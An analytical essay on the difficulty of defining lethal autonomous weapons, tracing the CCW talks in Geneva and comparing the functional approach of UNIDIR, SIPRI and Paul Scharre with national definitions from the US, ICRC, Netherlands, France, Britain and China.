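# Can lethal autonomous weapons be precisely defined? The work of SIPRI, UNIDIR and Paul Scharre

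## Why the talks on autonomous weapons began with a definition

A lethal autonomous weapon system, in the commonest usage, is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Diplomats shorten the plural to LAWS; campaigners say "killer robots". Governments began to discuss these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2013, and the talks went on for years without an agreed definition. (Several governments reject even the usage just given.)

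A possible reason why agreement was so hard comes from research by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whose book *Army of None* appeared in 2018. All three treat autonomy as a property of particular tasks within a weapon, such as navigating or picking a target, and almost any weapon may perform some of those tasks by itself. If that is right, autonomous weapons do not form a class of objects in the way that landmines do, and any treaty's list of them will be wrong in places. People expected such a class largely because of the treaty under which the talks take place.

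### How the subject reached Geneva

That treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which bans or restricts weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself is short, and its rules are in protocols that states negotiate and add as needed. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that doctors cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from war. The treaty had 123 parties at the time. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision, and they meet about every five years to review the convention and its protocols.

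Autonomous weapons did not come up at the 2011 review conference. Human Rights Watch (2016) could not recall a single government or campaign group that had mentioned them. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, and in the same year Human Rights Watch published its case against "killer robots". In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, recommended a moratorium on developing such weapons, citing the right to life and human dignity. Almost two dozen states spoke when the UN Human Rights Council debated the matter that May.

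France then took the issue to the CCW, where its ambassador proposed an informal meeting of experts. In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold one for four days the following May (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, 2013). Mary Wareham, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had asked the November gathering, on behalf of 44 non-governmental organisations, for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons (*Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, 2013).

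When governments moved the discussion from the Human Rights Council to the CCW, they framed autonomous weapons mainly as a problem for the laws of war, according to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer for delegates. The council can consider police forces and rubber bullets, whereas the CCW deals with armed conflict and usually with particular kinds of weapon. If the talks succeeded, the natural result would be a sixth protocol, which would have to specify which weapons it covers.

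### The case for defining first, and the doubts about it

A government that signs a ban needs to know which weapons in its arsenal or its laboratories it is giving up, and its neighbours need to be able to tell whether it has cheated. Britain argued at the third expert meeting, in April 2016, that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define," according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016).

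Past practice also encouraged delegates to start with a definition. Earlier CCW talks had described physical objects by their technical specifications, range, payload and intended operating environment. UNIDIR recounts that delegates would split a class of weapon into good and bad members, then haggle over technical criteria devised by the weapons' own users, sometimes neglecting the harm that had prompted the talks. The blinding laser, which campaigners often cited and which states banned in 1995 before any confirmed use, is a device that can be described by what it is built to do. A Reaper drone with a remote pilot, however, could look identical to one that flew and fired by itself, because the difference would lie in the software, as a participant in the talks noted in Ethics & International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016).

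Campaigners faced the same difficulty. In August 2016 Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a ban through a new protocol, but said in the same statement that it was "not just trying to regulate or even ban a specific weapon". It was worried about a change in the nature of warfare, which is hard to write into the scope clause of a weapons treaty.

Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) reported that by the April meeting, delegates were arguing less over how to define autonomy than over whether to define it at all. China held that "first, we must know what autonomy means". Campaigners suspected that such demands were a delaying tactic. There is some support for this suspicion, since China, India and Russia all declined to offer their own definitions. India called the proposed definitions "self-serving". The legal expert Gro Nystuen reminded the meeting that negotiators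 usually settle definitions at the end of treaty talks, and that some treaties never define their weapons exhaustively.

Brazil thought autonomous weapons were different because they did not yet exist. According to the essay in Ethics & International Affairs, negotiators could manage without a precise definition of older weapons because decades of experience had made their effects familiar. That explanation does not fit blinding lasers well, since nobody had decades of experience with them either. Still, delegates in 1995 could at least picture the injury they wanted to prevent, while those in 2016 had quite different machines in mind from one another.

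The states mostly agreed that LAWS do not exist. At least sixteen, including the United States, Russia, Israel and Britain, affirmed this at the April meeting, although nobody has managed to define such weapons. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, since 1980. Once its crew has switched it on, it can fire without further human action at incoming objects that match its stored signatures. If the Phalanx is a lethal autonomous weapon, then LAWS already exist, but deciding whether it is one requires a definition.

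### What states asked the expert group to do

The compromise was a *working* definition, a provisional one that would let delegates talk about the same thing. On 16 December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all states, to meet for ten days in 2017 under Amandeep Singh Gill of India. In April, states had agreed to recommend that the group "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" and consider "identification of characteristics and elaboration of a working definition of LAWS".

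This wording leaves open what the definition is for. UNIDIR pressed states to decide whether they were describing a broad category, much of which might be harmless, or only the part of it that needed rules. A definition of the broad category can be generous, but every word in a definition of the part that needs rules may determine whether a particular missile is legal. Some governments seemed unwilling even to start on the broad definition, perhaps because they feared it would cast doubt on weapons they already had.

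Support for a ban grew in the meantime, although states had not agreed on a definition. Fourteen states backed a ban in April 2016. Five more joined at the December conference, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016). The total was still 19 in October 2017, shortly before the expert group held its first meeting on 13–17 November. A year later, the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) still recorded that some delegations thought a working definition essential and that others were content to go on without one.

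### The terms in use

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with the environment. Sensors supply data, software turns the data into a decision, and the machine acts. The word means less in this debate than in philosophy. It requires neither free will nor great intelligence, so a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous at vacuuming.

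The *critical functions* are the tasks that people worry most about automating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, used the phrase at an expert meeting in March 2014 for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The list is usually shortened to selecting and attacking. Navigation is not a critical function, and few governments object to a missile that steers itself to a place.

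Another set of terms describes the human's position. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human *out of the loop* can neither approve the attack nor stop it. These terms are useful, but they describe human control less fully than they seem to. UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) repeats an example from the campaign group Article 36, in which a person in the loop presses the fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, and so contributes nothing that a wire could not.

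The phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to name what the button-presser lacks. Most states at the April 2016 meeting embraced it, Just Security reported, though they had no agreed meaning for it. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the German chair settled on a new phrase, "appropriate human involvement". France made the more serious objection that if a LAWS is a *fully* autonomous weapon, then a weapon under meaningful human control is not a LAWS, and demanding such control of LAWS is a contradiction. The contradiction can be avoided if a human may control where and when a weapon operates while the machine picks the target. That requires specifying which tasks the human controls, a question that leads to the research from UNIDIR, SIPRI and Scharre.

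### Who wrote the research, and who drew on whom

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN that studies disarmament. It launched its project in 2013, and in March 2014 it gathered specialists in law, ethics, artificial intelligence and military strategy for three days, including Heyns and Richard Moyes of Article 36. The meeting led to the 2014 paper, which the Netherlands and Switzerland funded. The paper is eleven pages long and was written for officials who did not yet know what they needed to know. It recommends identifying the functions of concern and postponing any definition based on technology. UNIDIR then published more short papers, on human control, ethics and accidents, followed by the 2017 primer, which it wrote for the new expert group with German funding. Both the 2014 paper and the primer use a conceptual method, sorting out concerns and terms and comparing proposals.

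Vincent Boulanin, who led SIPRI's study, and Maaike Verbruggen spent a year on it with funds from Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. They reviewed the technical literature, interviewed experts, surveyed military research projects in the main arms-producing countries, and built a dataset of 381 military systems with autonomous functions. They wrote for diplomats and campaigners, and SIPRI released the results the week the expert group first met. Their first recommendation was that states should discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" and drop LAWS as a general category.

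After serving in the US Army's Rangers, Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and played a leading role in the work behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Just Security's short biography, *Paul Scharre*. That policy, the directive of November 2012, contains the most common definition of an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets once activated. Scharre therefore contributed to one of the rival definitions before writing about all of them. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) is written for the general public and draws on military history and on interviews with defence experts, ethicists, psychologists and activists. It concludes that armies should use the technology where it makes war more precise and humane, without giving up human judgment.

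The footnotes link the work of SIPRI, UNIDIR and Scharre, which suggests that they did not reach the same answer independently. Boulanin and Verbruggen base their definition of autonomy on one by Andrew Williams, from a 2015 NATO volume that Williams and Scharre edited, and they take their division of autonomy into three dimensions from Scharre's chapter in it. They cite UNIDIR's 2014 paper for the claim that autonomy is best understood function by function. UNIDIR's 2017 primer refers readers to an earlier SIPRI paper by Boulanin for a similar classification of definitions, and to work by Scharre and a co-author on the technology. Even the 2014 paper, the earliest of the set, cites the Pentagon directive as an example of how to name the functions that matter.

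They also met in person. Scharre briefed delegates at the 2015 expert meeting. In April 2016 he spoke at a UNIDIR event, and Boulanin presented SIPRI's project to the talks. UNIDIR and SIPRI also shared funders, including Switzerland, which had proposed in 2016 that states define LAWS by the tasks they carry out. Both institutes say their sponsors do not influence their views, and nothing in the record suggests otherwise. But the idea of defining these weapons by function circulated among a small group of people who read each other's work and invited each other to events.

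The idea may still be right, but their agreement should count for about as much as one well-argued case. Only SIPRI's dataset could add independent evidence, and it needs careful reading because Boulanin and Verbruggen chose the functional approach for their study and recorded each system's autonomous capabilities accordingly. The dataset therefore can't prove that functions are the right thing to count, though it can show whether real weapons mix autonomous and human tasks so thoroughly that a label for the whole weapon gives little information.

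## Autonomy as a property of a weapon's functions

### The line from remote control to full autonomy

Descriptions of autonomy in weapons often place them on a line that runs from remotely controlled machines, such as a drone with a pilot on the ground, through automatic and automated systems to fully autonomous weapons. When UNIDIR surveyed the subject in 2014, military systems clustered near the remote-control end, though some states had expressed interest in greater autonomy. If the line were a good description, defining an autonomous weapon would mean agreeing on a point along it.

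UNIDIR thought the scale of autonomy was clear only at the bottom, where a person makes every decision about a remotely controlled machine. Further up, states, manufacturers and experts put the same weapon in different places. Many reports described C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as firing automatically, while other people insisted that a human was in the loop every time. Better information would settle some of these disagreements but not all, because a weapon can steer itself without choosing what to hit, and a single position on a scale can't record both facts. UNIDIR asked, "Autonomous in relation to what function?"

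A weapon carries out many tasks, and engineers can automate some of them while leaving the rest to people. People worry much more about the critical functions, selecting and attacking targets, than about navigation. Calling the whole weapon autonomous doesn't specify whether the machine performs those critical functions. UNIDIR concluded that autonomy is a characteristic "attached to a function or functions, not an object in itself", and a crew may be able to switch it on and off.

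Hardly anyone denies that engineers can automate tasks separately, or that firing matters more than steering. A label for the whole weapon could still be informative if people agreed on which task it refers to. In *Army of None*, for example, Scharre calls the machine gun an automatic weapon even though a soldier has to aim it, and this confuses nobody because "automatic" refers to reloading and firing. People have not reached a similar agreement about which task "autonomous" refers to in "autonomous weapon".

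### Three scales at once

Autonomy is hard to define partly because people use the word for three different things, as Scharre (2015) pointed out in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*. The first is the task that the machine performs. The second is the human's relation to the machine during that task, which ranges from approving each action, through supervising, to having no way to intervene. The third is the machine's sophistication, which ranges from a simple mechanical response to behaviour that nobody could predict by inspecting the code. The line that UNIDIR criticised mixes the second and third meanings, since "remotely controlled" describes where the human is and "automated" describes how the machine works.

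Scharre treats the three dimensions as independent, so that autonomy exists on "three spectrums simultaneously". A weapon can be high on one and low on another, and increasing its autonomy on one doesn't increase it on the others. The word "spectrum" is therefore misleading if it suggests a single scale for all weapons.

Whether a landmine is more autonomous than a cruise missile depends on the scale used. Once a landmine is in place, nobody supervises it, and it kills or maims whoever steps on it without a person having picked the victim. Its mechanism is simple, however. Scharre compares it to a toaster, which also runs without a human and relies on a simple switch, but performs a harmless task. A cruise missile that navigates by matching the ground below it against a stored map is much more sophisticated, and its operators often can't recall it after launch, but it only follows a route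 to a target that somebody chose beforehand.

A human's relation to a machine can change while the machine stays the same. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, operates under supervision while its owner is at home and can free it when it gets stuck. When the owner goes out, the same Roomba is fully autonomous, in the sense that nobody can intervene. Scharre often came home to find that his Roomba had nudged the bathroom door shut behind it and cleaned only the bathroom.

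The task scale is also complicated, because an attack involves many tasks. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists them: acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing possible targets, aiming, selecting and prioritising targets, timing the shot, homing in, and detonating. A machine may do any number of these. "Targeting" therefore refers to several tasks, and saying that a weapon targets autonomously is only slightly more specific than saying that it is autonomous.

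The three scales are logically independent, but they may be less so in practice. *Army of None* notes that more intelligent machines can take on harder tasks in harder surroundings. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that machines become more autonomous as they become more intelligent only because humans choose to give them more autonomy. If armies keep making that choice, the scales will tend to rise together. The old single line might then describe the general trend fairly well, but it would still be a poor guide to any particular weapon.

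### The same weapon in different surroundings

UNIDIR's 2014 paper went beyond these scales. Drawing on an unpublished paper by Kris Hammond, one of its experts, it listed seven variables that bear on how autonomous a system is and on whether people will accept it:

- goal-satisfying actions, meaning whether the system generates its own goals or receives them as orders, and whether anyone vets its plans
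- predictability
- communication, both how often people communicate with the system and how precise they have to be, since a vague instruction leaves more for the machine to interpret
- depth of reasoning
- the precision of its sensors, and its capacity to combine several kinds of sensor into one view
- bounds on its location or operating environment
- functions, meaning the actions available to it, such as navigation, targeting or releasing a weapon

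These variables depend on one another. A simple environment requires less reasoning and fewer kinds of action, which makes the system more predictable. A system with only a few possible actions stays fairly predictable even in a complex environment. UNIDIR therefore wanted states to consider how the variables interact, without working through endless permutations.

The environment can change how people judge a weapon's autonomy, even if everything else stays the same. UNIDIR expected people to be fairly comfortable with a highly autonomous underwater system that deals with sea mines, because it operates in a remote, uncluttered and slow-changing environment. It expected them to judge the same degree of autonomy very differently in a city, where civilians and their buildings are mixed with military targets. A city has more people who could be hit by mistake, and the weapon is also more likely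 to make mistakes there. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that target-recognition software works reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rise significantly when the weather worsens or the scene becomes cluttered.

UNIDIR also pointed to defensive weapons that had operated for over 30 years with little or no real-time human control and had generated little debate. It took the limited debate as a sign of acceptance, but this is weak evidence because many people may not have known about these weapons. The weapons are also defensive, fire at objects and operate in uncluttered surroundings, so their history can't show which of these reassuring features made them acceptable.

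Functions are only one item on UNIDIR's list, so the claim that autonomy belongs to functions simplifies UNIDIR's position. UNIDIR is closer to saying that a function matters together with where it is performed and under what limits. The commander who deploys the weapon sets some of those limits, and inspecting the hardware would not reveal them.

### SIPRI's count of 381 systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen adopted Scharre's three scales and gave priority to the task. They wrote that treating autonomy as a general attribute of a system is "imprecise, if not meaningless", because the nature of the tasks matters more than the system's overall level of autonomy. They kept the other two scales, and argued that the human's control and the machine's sophistication may differ from one function to the next, and that an operator's power to intervene may change during a mission.

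Their account of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, illustrates the point. Simple machines follow fixed rules of the form "if this, then that". The Meteor's homing software is more advanced. It uses a model of the world and a numerical measure of success to compare possible actions and find the quickest and most energy-efficient route. This is the missile's most sophisticated function, but it is among the least troubling because the route leads to a predetermined target.

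People use the word "autonomous" imprecisely, but it is not meaningless, for the same reason that "automatic weapon" is not. Researchers at SIPRI and UNIDIR were not the only ones impatient with labels for whole systems. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money. It argued that humans supervise all systems to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous weapons just as there are no fully autonomous sailors.

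SIPRI's dataset contained 381 military systems as of April 2017. Of these, 175 were armed and 195 were not, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 11 were armed. A system qualified if it performed at least one function autonomously in any of five areas, which included intelligence (collecting and processing information), interoperability (working with other machines or with people) and health management (for example, managing a machine's power supply and faults). The totals below include systems whose armed status is unclear.

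| Area of autonomous function | Armed | Unarmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 83 | 184 | 277 |
| Targeting | 130 | 23 | 154 |
| Intelligence | 11 | 42 | 56 |
| Interoperability | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Health management | 16 | 26 | 42 |

Mobility is the most common area of autonomy overall, but among armed systems targeting is well ahead. The 154 systems with autonomous targeting differ greatly in what they leave to people. In 50 of them, the software may find, track and rank targets, but a person decides whether to attack. Another 49 can attack without direct human involvement. Most of these protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally under supervision, and their crews use the autonomous mode when a human would be too slow. For 31 more, mostly air defence systems, it is unclear whether the machine can attack by itself. The last 24 are not known to carry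 weapons and send what they find to a weapon or to commanders.

There is some doubt about the figure of 49 because, according to its footnote, open sources did not show whether the systems could attack without an operator's approval. The footnote probably belongs with the 31 unclear cases, where it makes much more sense, but if it is in the right place, the 49 are unclear as well.

The recognition software was crude. Engineers invented it in the 1970s, and it still works by comparing sensor data with stored signatures. It typically recognises tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used it to detect people, and they could not distinguish civilians from soldiers.

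Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, seemed likely to improve on this. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that, as of 2017, it was used for target recognition only in experimental research. Developers lacked suitable training images, partly because militaries classify them, and nobody could be sure how a trained system would react to something very unlike its examples. Because these findings date from 2017, they don't show what armies field today.

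The dataset has other limits. It is a non-comprehensive sample covering 12 large arms-producing countries. The researchers used open sources such as press releases, company websites and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system but often struggled to find them. Development was complete for only 225 of the systems. They also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because mapping those would have required a separate study. This is a large gap, since homing missiles are among the oldest and most widespread weapons with autonomous functions.

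### Automated or autonomous: the case for judging the whole machine

Some engineers and governments use "autonomy" more strictly, to mean a capability that a machine either has or lacks. By their definition, most of the weapons that others call autonomous are merely automated. Scharre uses thermostats to explain the usual grades, which are automatic, automated and autonomous. An old mechanical thermostat is *automatic* because it turns on the heating when the room gets cold. A programmable one is *automated* because it also takes account of the day and time, but an owner who knows the settings can predict what it will do. An *autonomous* system pursues a goal in ways that its user can't fully foresee, like the thermostat in Scharre's early essay that learns its owner's habits.

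The strictest definitions require an autonomous system to have some form of understanding. Andrew Williams, whose simpler definition of autonomy SIPRI adapted, also wrote that an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A British doctrine note required the same situational understanding as a human, according to Drone Wars UK (2011), a group critical of armed drones. The note acknowledged that companies might call their systems autonomous when the military would not. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British Parliament, cites a milder definition from the government's defence laboratory, in which an autonomous system uses AI to choose its own course of action and can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance.

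This distinction matters because two weapons might perform the same functions under the same supervision and still differ greatly in how far their users can foresee what they will do. A list of functions would not include this difference. UNIDIR's 2017 primer gives the clearest case, a system that continues to learn after deployment. Inspectors may have tested it thoroughly, but it soon differs from the system they tested.

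Nobody can say where the boundary between automated and autonomous systems lies. Scharre used the self-driving car as an example of an automated system in 2015, but as an example of an autonomous one by 2018. *Army of None* suggests that people consider a new machine autonomous until they understand it, and then decide that it is only automated. This could explain why classifications shift, although the self-driving car moved in the opposite direction. Scharre writes that the distinction is "principally in the mind of the user". That may be too dismissive, since software that follows fixed rules does differ from software that plans. But the Meteor has both a planning function and a target that humans chose, so even this technical difference is primarily between functions rather than between weapons.

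A strict capability test also excludes too much. The 49 systems in SIPRI's count that can attack without direct human involvement do so by comparing signals with a stored library. A test of sophistication would class them as automated and therefore of no concern, although the human's role in their use makes them the systems that people want to discuss. Tom Watts made a similar complaint to a parliamentary committee about the British wording on "higher-level intent", which he said set a "very high (and possibly unattainable) technical bar" (*Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). By then the Ministry of Defence had already withdrawn the publication containing the phrase in favour of a newer one on air power.

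UNIDIR's own primer gives a better argument for looking at the whole system. Machines that cannot individually both select and attack a target may be able to do so when connected. Some of the 24 apparently unarmed systems in SIPRI's count already pass target information to other weapons. An inspector who examined each machine separately would find nothing to object to. Spazian and colleagues therefore recommend treating these weapons as "systems of systems", with their sensors, software and controls considered together. This is compatible with the functional view, because selecting and attacking are still the functions of concern, but somebody has to decide which components belong to the system before identifying its functions.

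### Whether the count could have come out differently

Boulanin and Verbruggen's project at SIPRI adopted the functional view in a primer of December 2016, four months before the date of its published count. The primer contains the phrase "imprecise, if not meaningless" and sorts autonomous functions into nearly the same five areas. The researchers then looked for and recorded systems with functions in those areas, so the functional view did not emerge from their data.

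The count is still evidence that a system can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Most of the unarmed systems steer themselves but do not identify targets. The stronger evidence is that the machine identifies targets in both the group of 50 and the group of 49, while the two groups differ in who decides to attack. If every system had been autonomous in all its functions or in none, a single label would have been enough, and the count would have been evidence against the view. It doesn't show how often functions are automated separately across the world's arsenals, because a system needed only one autonomous function to enter the sample, and that rule favours mixed cases.

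To code systems by function, the researchers also had to decide when a function is autonomous, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Most of the military systems with "autonomous navigation" follow coordinates that a human has entered, and Boulanin and Verbruggen concede that these systems are arguably "not truly autonomous". They report a similar debate about targeting software. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, the researcher Heather Roff raised the same doubt about the verb "select" in the Pentagon's definition, asking, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

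The functional approach does not fully resolve the dispute over definitions, but it narrows the dispute and makes it easier to settle by examining a machine. People who disagree about whether an air-defence gun is autonomous can still agree that it compares radar signals with a library and, in one of its modes, fires without waiting for the crew.

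## Where the proposed definitions draw the line

By late 2017, some of the definitions available to delegates in Geneva covered almost every modern weapon, while others covered no existing weapon. In its primer that year, UNIDIR sorted the definitions by whether they described a technology, the human's role, or the tasks the machine performs.

### Technology, human role or task

CCW delegates were used to technical definitions, which describe an object. UNIDIR objects to such definitions not only because engineers can add autonomy to any weapon, but also because the definitions go out of date quickly, and treaty members who are short of money may not review them often enough. Governments could also follow a definition's wording while ignoring its purpose. For example, if they accepted defensive weapons and restricted offensive ones, a laser accepted for shooting down drones could still attack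 other targets with no change to its hardware. An army might also put a gun on a driverless supply convoy to protect the cargo, giving the convoy everything an autonomous weapon has, although nobody designed it as one.

Governments without technical experts find it easier to discuss the human's role, and focusing on that role fits the laws of war, which hold people responsible for attacks. But automation changes how people behave, and a weapon is harder to test when a person counts as one of its parts. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe how human control failed on the USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly reported that an approaching aircraft was climbing and using a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, mistook it for an attacking warplane and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

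Task-based definitions don't depend on any particular technology, and UNIDIR thought them simple enough for broad agreement. But they may cover too much. Some existing weapons select and attack targets, and modern armies also choose targets with the help of many systems far from the weapon.

Boulanin and Verbruggen used similar groups but classified the definitions differently. They classified the American definition as based on human control, the British one as based on capability, and those of the ICRC and Switzerland as based on task. UNIDIR classified the American definition as based on task, like the ICRC's. Both readings are reasonable, because the American and ICRC definitions each combine a task (the machine selects and attacks) with a human role (nobody intervenes). Definitions that combine the two have the difficulties of both approaches.

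### What the definitions cover

Under the US directive of 2012, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A person may still supervise and override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category covers fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody guides after launch, including those that start looking for the target in flight, as long as the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the missile detects only the intended targets. The same missile could therefore change category if a crew used it carelessly. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, so UNIDIR's criticisms concern the earlier wording.

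The ICRC's definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It explains "select" as "search for or detect, identify, track, select", and UNIDIR pointed out that this is circular. The ICRC wanted to include some existing weapons so that governments could examine why they accept those weapons. Calling a weapon autonomous in this sense doesn't imply that it is illegal.

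Switzerland went further and included weapons that carry out tasks governed by the laws of war "in partial or full replacement of a human". This wording usefully covers software that helps a commander judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. UNIDIR objected that the wording might also cover an unguided bomb if a computer helped plan the strike.

The Dutch definition is much narrower. It covers only weapons that select and engage targets matching predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy them, and whose attack nobody can stop once it has begun. The Dutch government argued that people keep control in a "wider loop", because they set the criteria, choose the weapon and estimate the civilian harm beforehand. UNIDIR replied that requiring the attack to be unstoppable excludes every weapon that its operators can recall. Perhaps only swarms and submersibles out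 of radio contact would still meet the definition.

France required a total absence of human supervision, with no communication link to the chain of command, and expected the weapon to be mobile and probably capable of learning. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022), which reviews twelve official definitions, notes that France said such weapons did not yet exist. France also expected the weapon to choose targets independently of its programmed criteria, to be unpredictable, and to comply fully with the laws of war. It is hard to see how an army could establish that a weapon had all three properties.

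Britain's requirement that the machine understand "higher-level intent" is even harder to meet, and UNIDIR thought it unclear how anyone could test for it. The campaign group Article 36 complained that Britain could promise not to build such weapons without accepting any constraint. Britain later adopted NATO's definition, under which an autonomous system pursues goals within set parameters and may take an unpredictable course of action. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, Britain kept its earlier definitions when it did this. It has since withdrawn the best-known one.

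China, which had declined to define lethal autonomous weapons in 2016, proposed five characteristics in 2018. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would add very little.

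The table below applies four of the definitions to four weapons: a landmine that explodes under a set weight; the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles, in automatic mode; a fire-and-forget missile that a pilot has launched at a chosen aircraft; and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto their source. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a definition's wording. The other verdicts come from the US directive, Scharre's classification of weapons, or France's statement that LAWS did not exist.

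| Weapon | United States (2012) | ICRC | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Only if a trigger can "select"* | Yes, if detecting is enough* | Only if a trigger can "select"* | No |
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes* | No, the crew can stop it* | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile | No, semi-autonomous | Unclear, as it tracks and attacks by itself* | No, the pilot chose the target* | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | No |

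The US directive exempts mines from its rules. The Harpy meets the Dutch definition, but its successor, the Harop, would not when used in a mode that lets an operator abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. The Harop would still search for targets in that mode.

### Whether the human or the machine selects

Most of the uncertainty in the table comes from the word "select". Suppose a commander loads a library of target types into a weapon and sends it to hunt for them. In UNIDIR's example, the weapon can recognise M1 tanks, Apache helicopters and Patriot missile batteries. The commander may have selected the targets by choosing the types, leaving the weapon only to match what it detects to the library. Or the weapon may be selecting when it attacks one tank and leaves another alone.

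If choosing a type of target counts as selecting a target, humans have selected the targets of nearly every weapon. The Phalanx fires at objects that are approaching, on course to hit the ship, and travelling within a speed range that people have set. Whoever launches a Harpy has chosen to attack radars, and even a landmine's designer has chosen the weight that sets it off. UNIDIR concluded that on this reading a machine would rarely, if ever, select a target. Only a weapon that created its own criteria for choosing targets would be autonomous, which is close to what France had in mind.

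If selection happens at the moment of attack, most weapons that search for their targets now count as autonomous, clearly including the Phalanx and the Harpy. An air-to-air missile that turns on its radar after launch and heads for the first aircraft it detects is arguably autonomous too. According to Scharre, American pilots call launching the AMRAAM missile this way going "maddog", and they have to make sure that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The missile can't distinguish the intended aircraft from others, and it hits the right one because the pilot has aimed it at a small enough area of sky.

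The US directive avoids both extremes by treating selection as the decision to engage an individual target or a "specific group" of targets, so the result depends on what counts as "specific". A column of tanks that a pilot has located is a specific group, but whether all the tanks in a province are is less clear. UNIDIR worried that commanders might in time stretch the idea to cover "vehicles" or "all military aged men". Under that reading, a weapon that hunted for such people by itself would still count as semi-autonomous, because a commander had chosen the category. This is a serious defect, since these are among the weapons that worry people most.

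### Scharre's line between homing missiles and the Harpy

Scharre called definitions based on a machine's intelligence "largely a fruitless exercise" in Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), an interview for a research project at the German armed forces' university in Munich. But he thinks autonomous weapons can be distinguished from other weapons by function. In *Army of None*, he defines them as weapons that can complete the whole engagement cycle alone, by searching for targets, deciding to engage them, and attacking.

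Homing missiles don't meet this definition, even if nobody can recall them after launch. They can search only briefly and over a small area, so launching one without knowing of a particular target would waste it. Scharre compares them to a police dog sent after a suspect, as opposed to a wild dog that decides for itself whom to attack. The Harpy does meet the definition. The person who launches it decides to destroy any enemy radars in an area, but the Harpy "itself chooses the specific radar it destroys", according to a passage from the book quoted by CNAS (2018), the think tank where Scharre works.

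The distinction is clearest when both weapons search for the same kind of target. In a talk about the book, Scharre compared the Harpy with an American anti-radiation missile that also homes in on radar signals. The pilot launches the missile at a radar already known to be there. The Harpy can search over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours, so its user only needs to think radars are likely to be in the area. The difference in what the two users know is large, but it is one of degree, and Scharre's definition doesn't specify how long or how widely a weapon must search before it becomes autonomous.

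The British Brimstone missile falls between these cases. Its operator can assign it an area, after judging whether civilians or friendly forces are there, and the missile then looks for armoured vehicles and rejects buses and cars. Boulanin and Verbruggen count it among the few guided munitions with some autonomy in selecting targets, and say that in this respect it works very much like a loitering weapon. Scharre told Metis that it has more autonomous features than earlier missiles but is not an autonomous weapon, though he conceded that the distinction seems sharp in principle but "gets blurry" in real weapons. He and the SIPRI researchers all favour a functional approach, but that did not settle how to classify Brimstone.

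In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz argued that a definition which captures "wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong", because people are mainly worried about future weapons. Their own findings make this test hard to apply. They reported that at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that select and engage targets under human supervision, and these are autonomous weapons under the US definition. The ICRC's approach seems better, because if a definition includes the Phalanx, governments have to explain why the Phalanx is acceptable, and the explanation may help them judge new weapons.

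### Weapons that are autonomous only in combination

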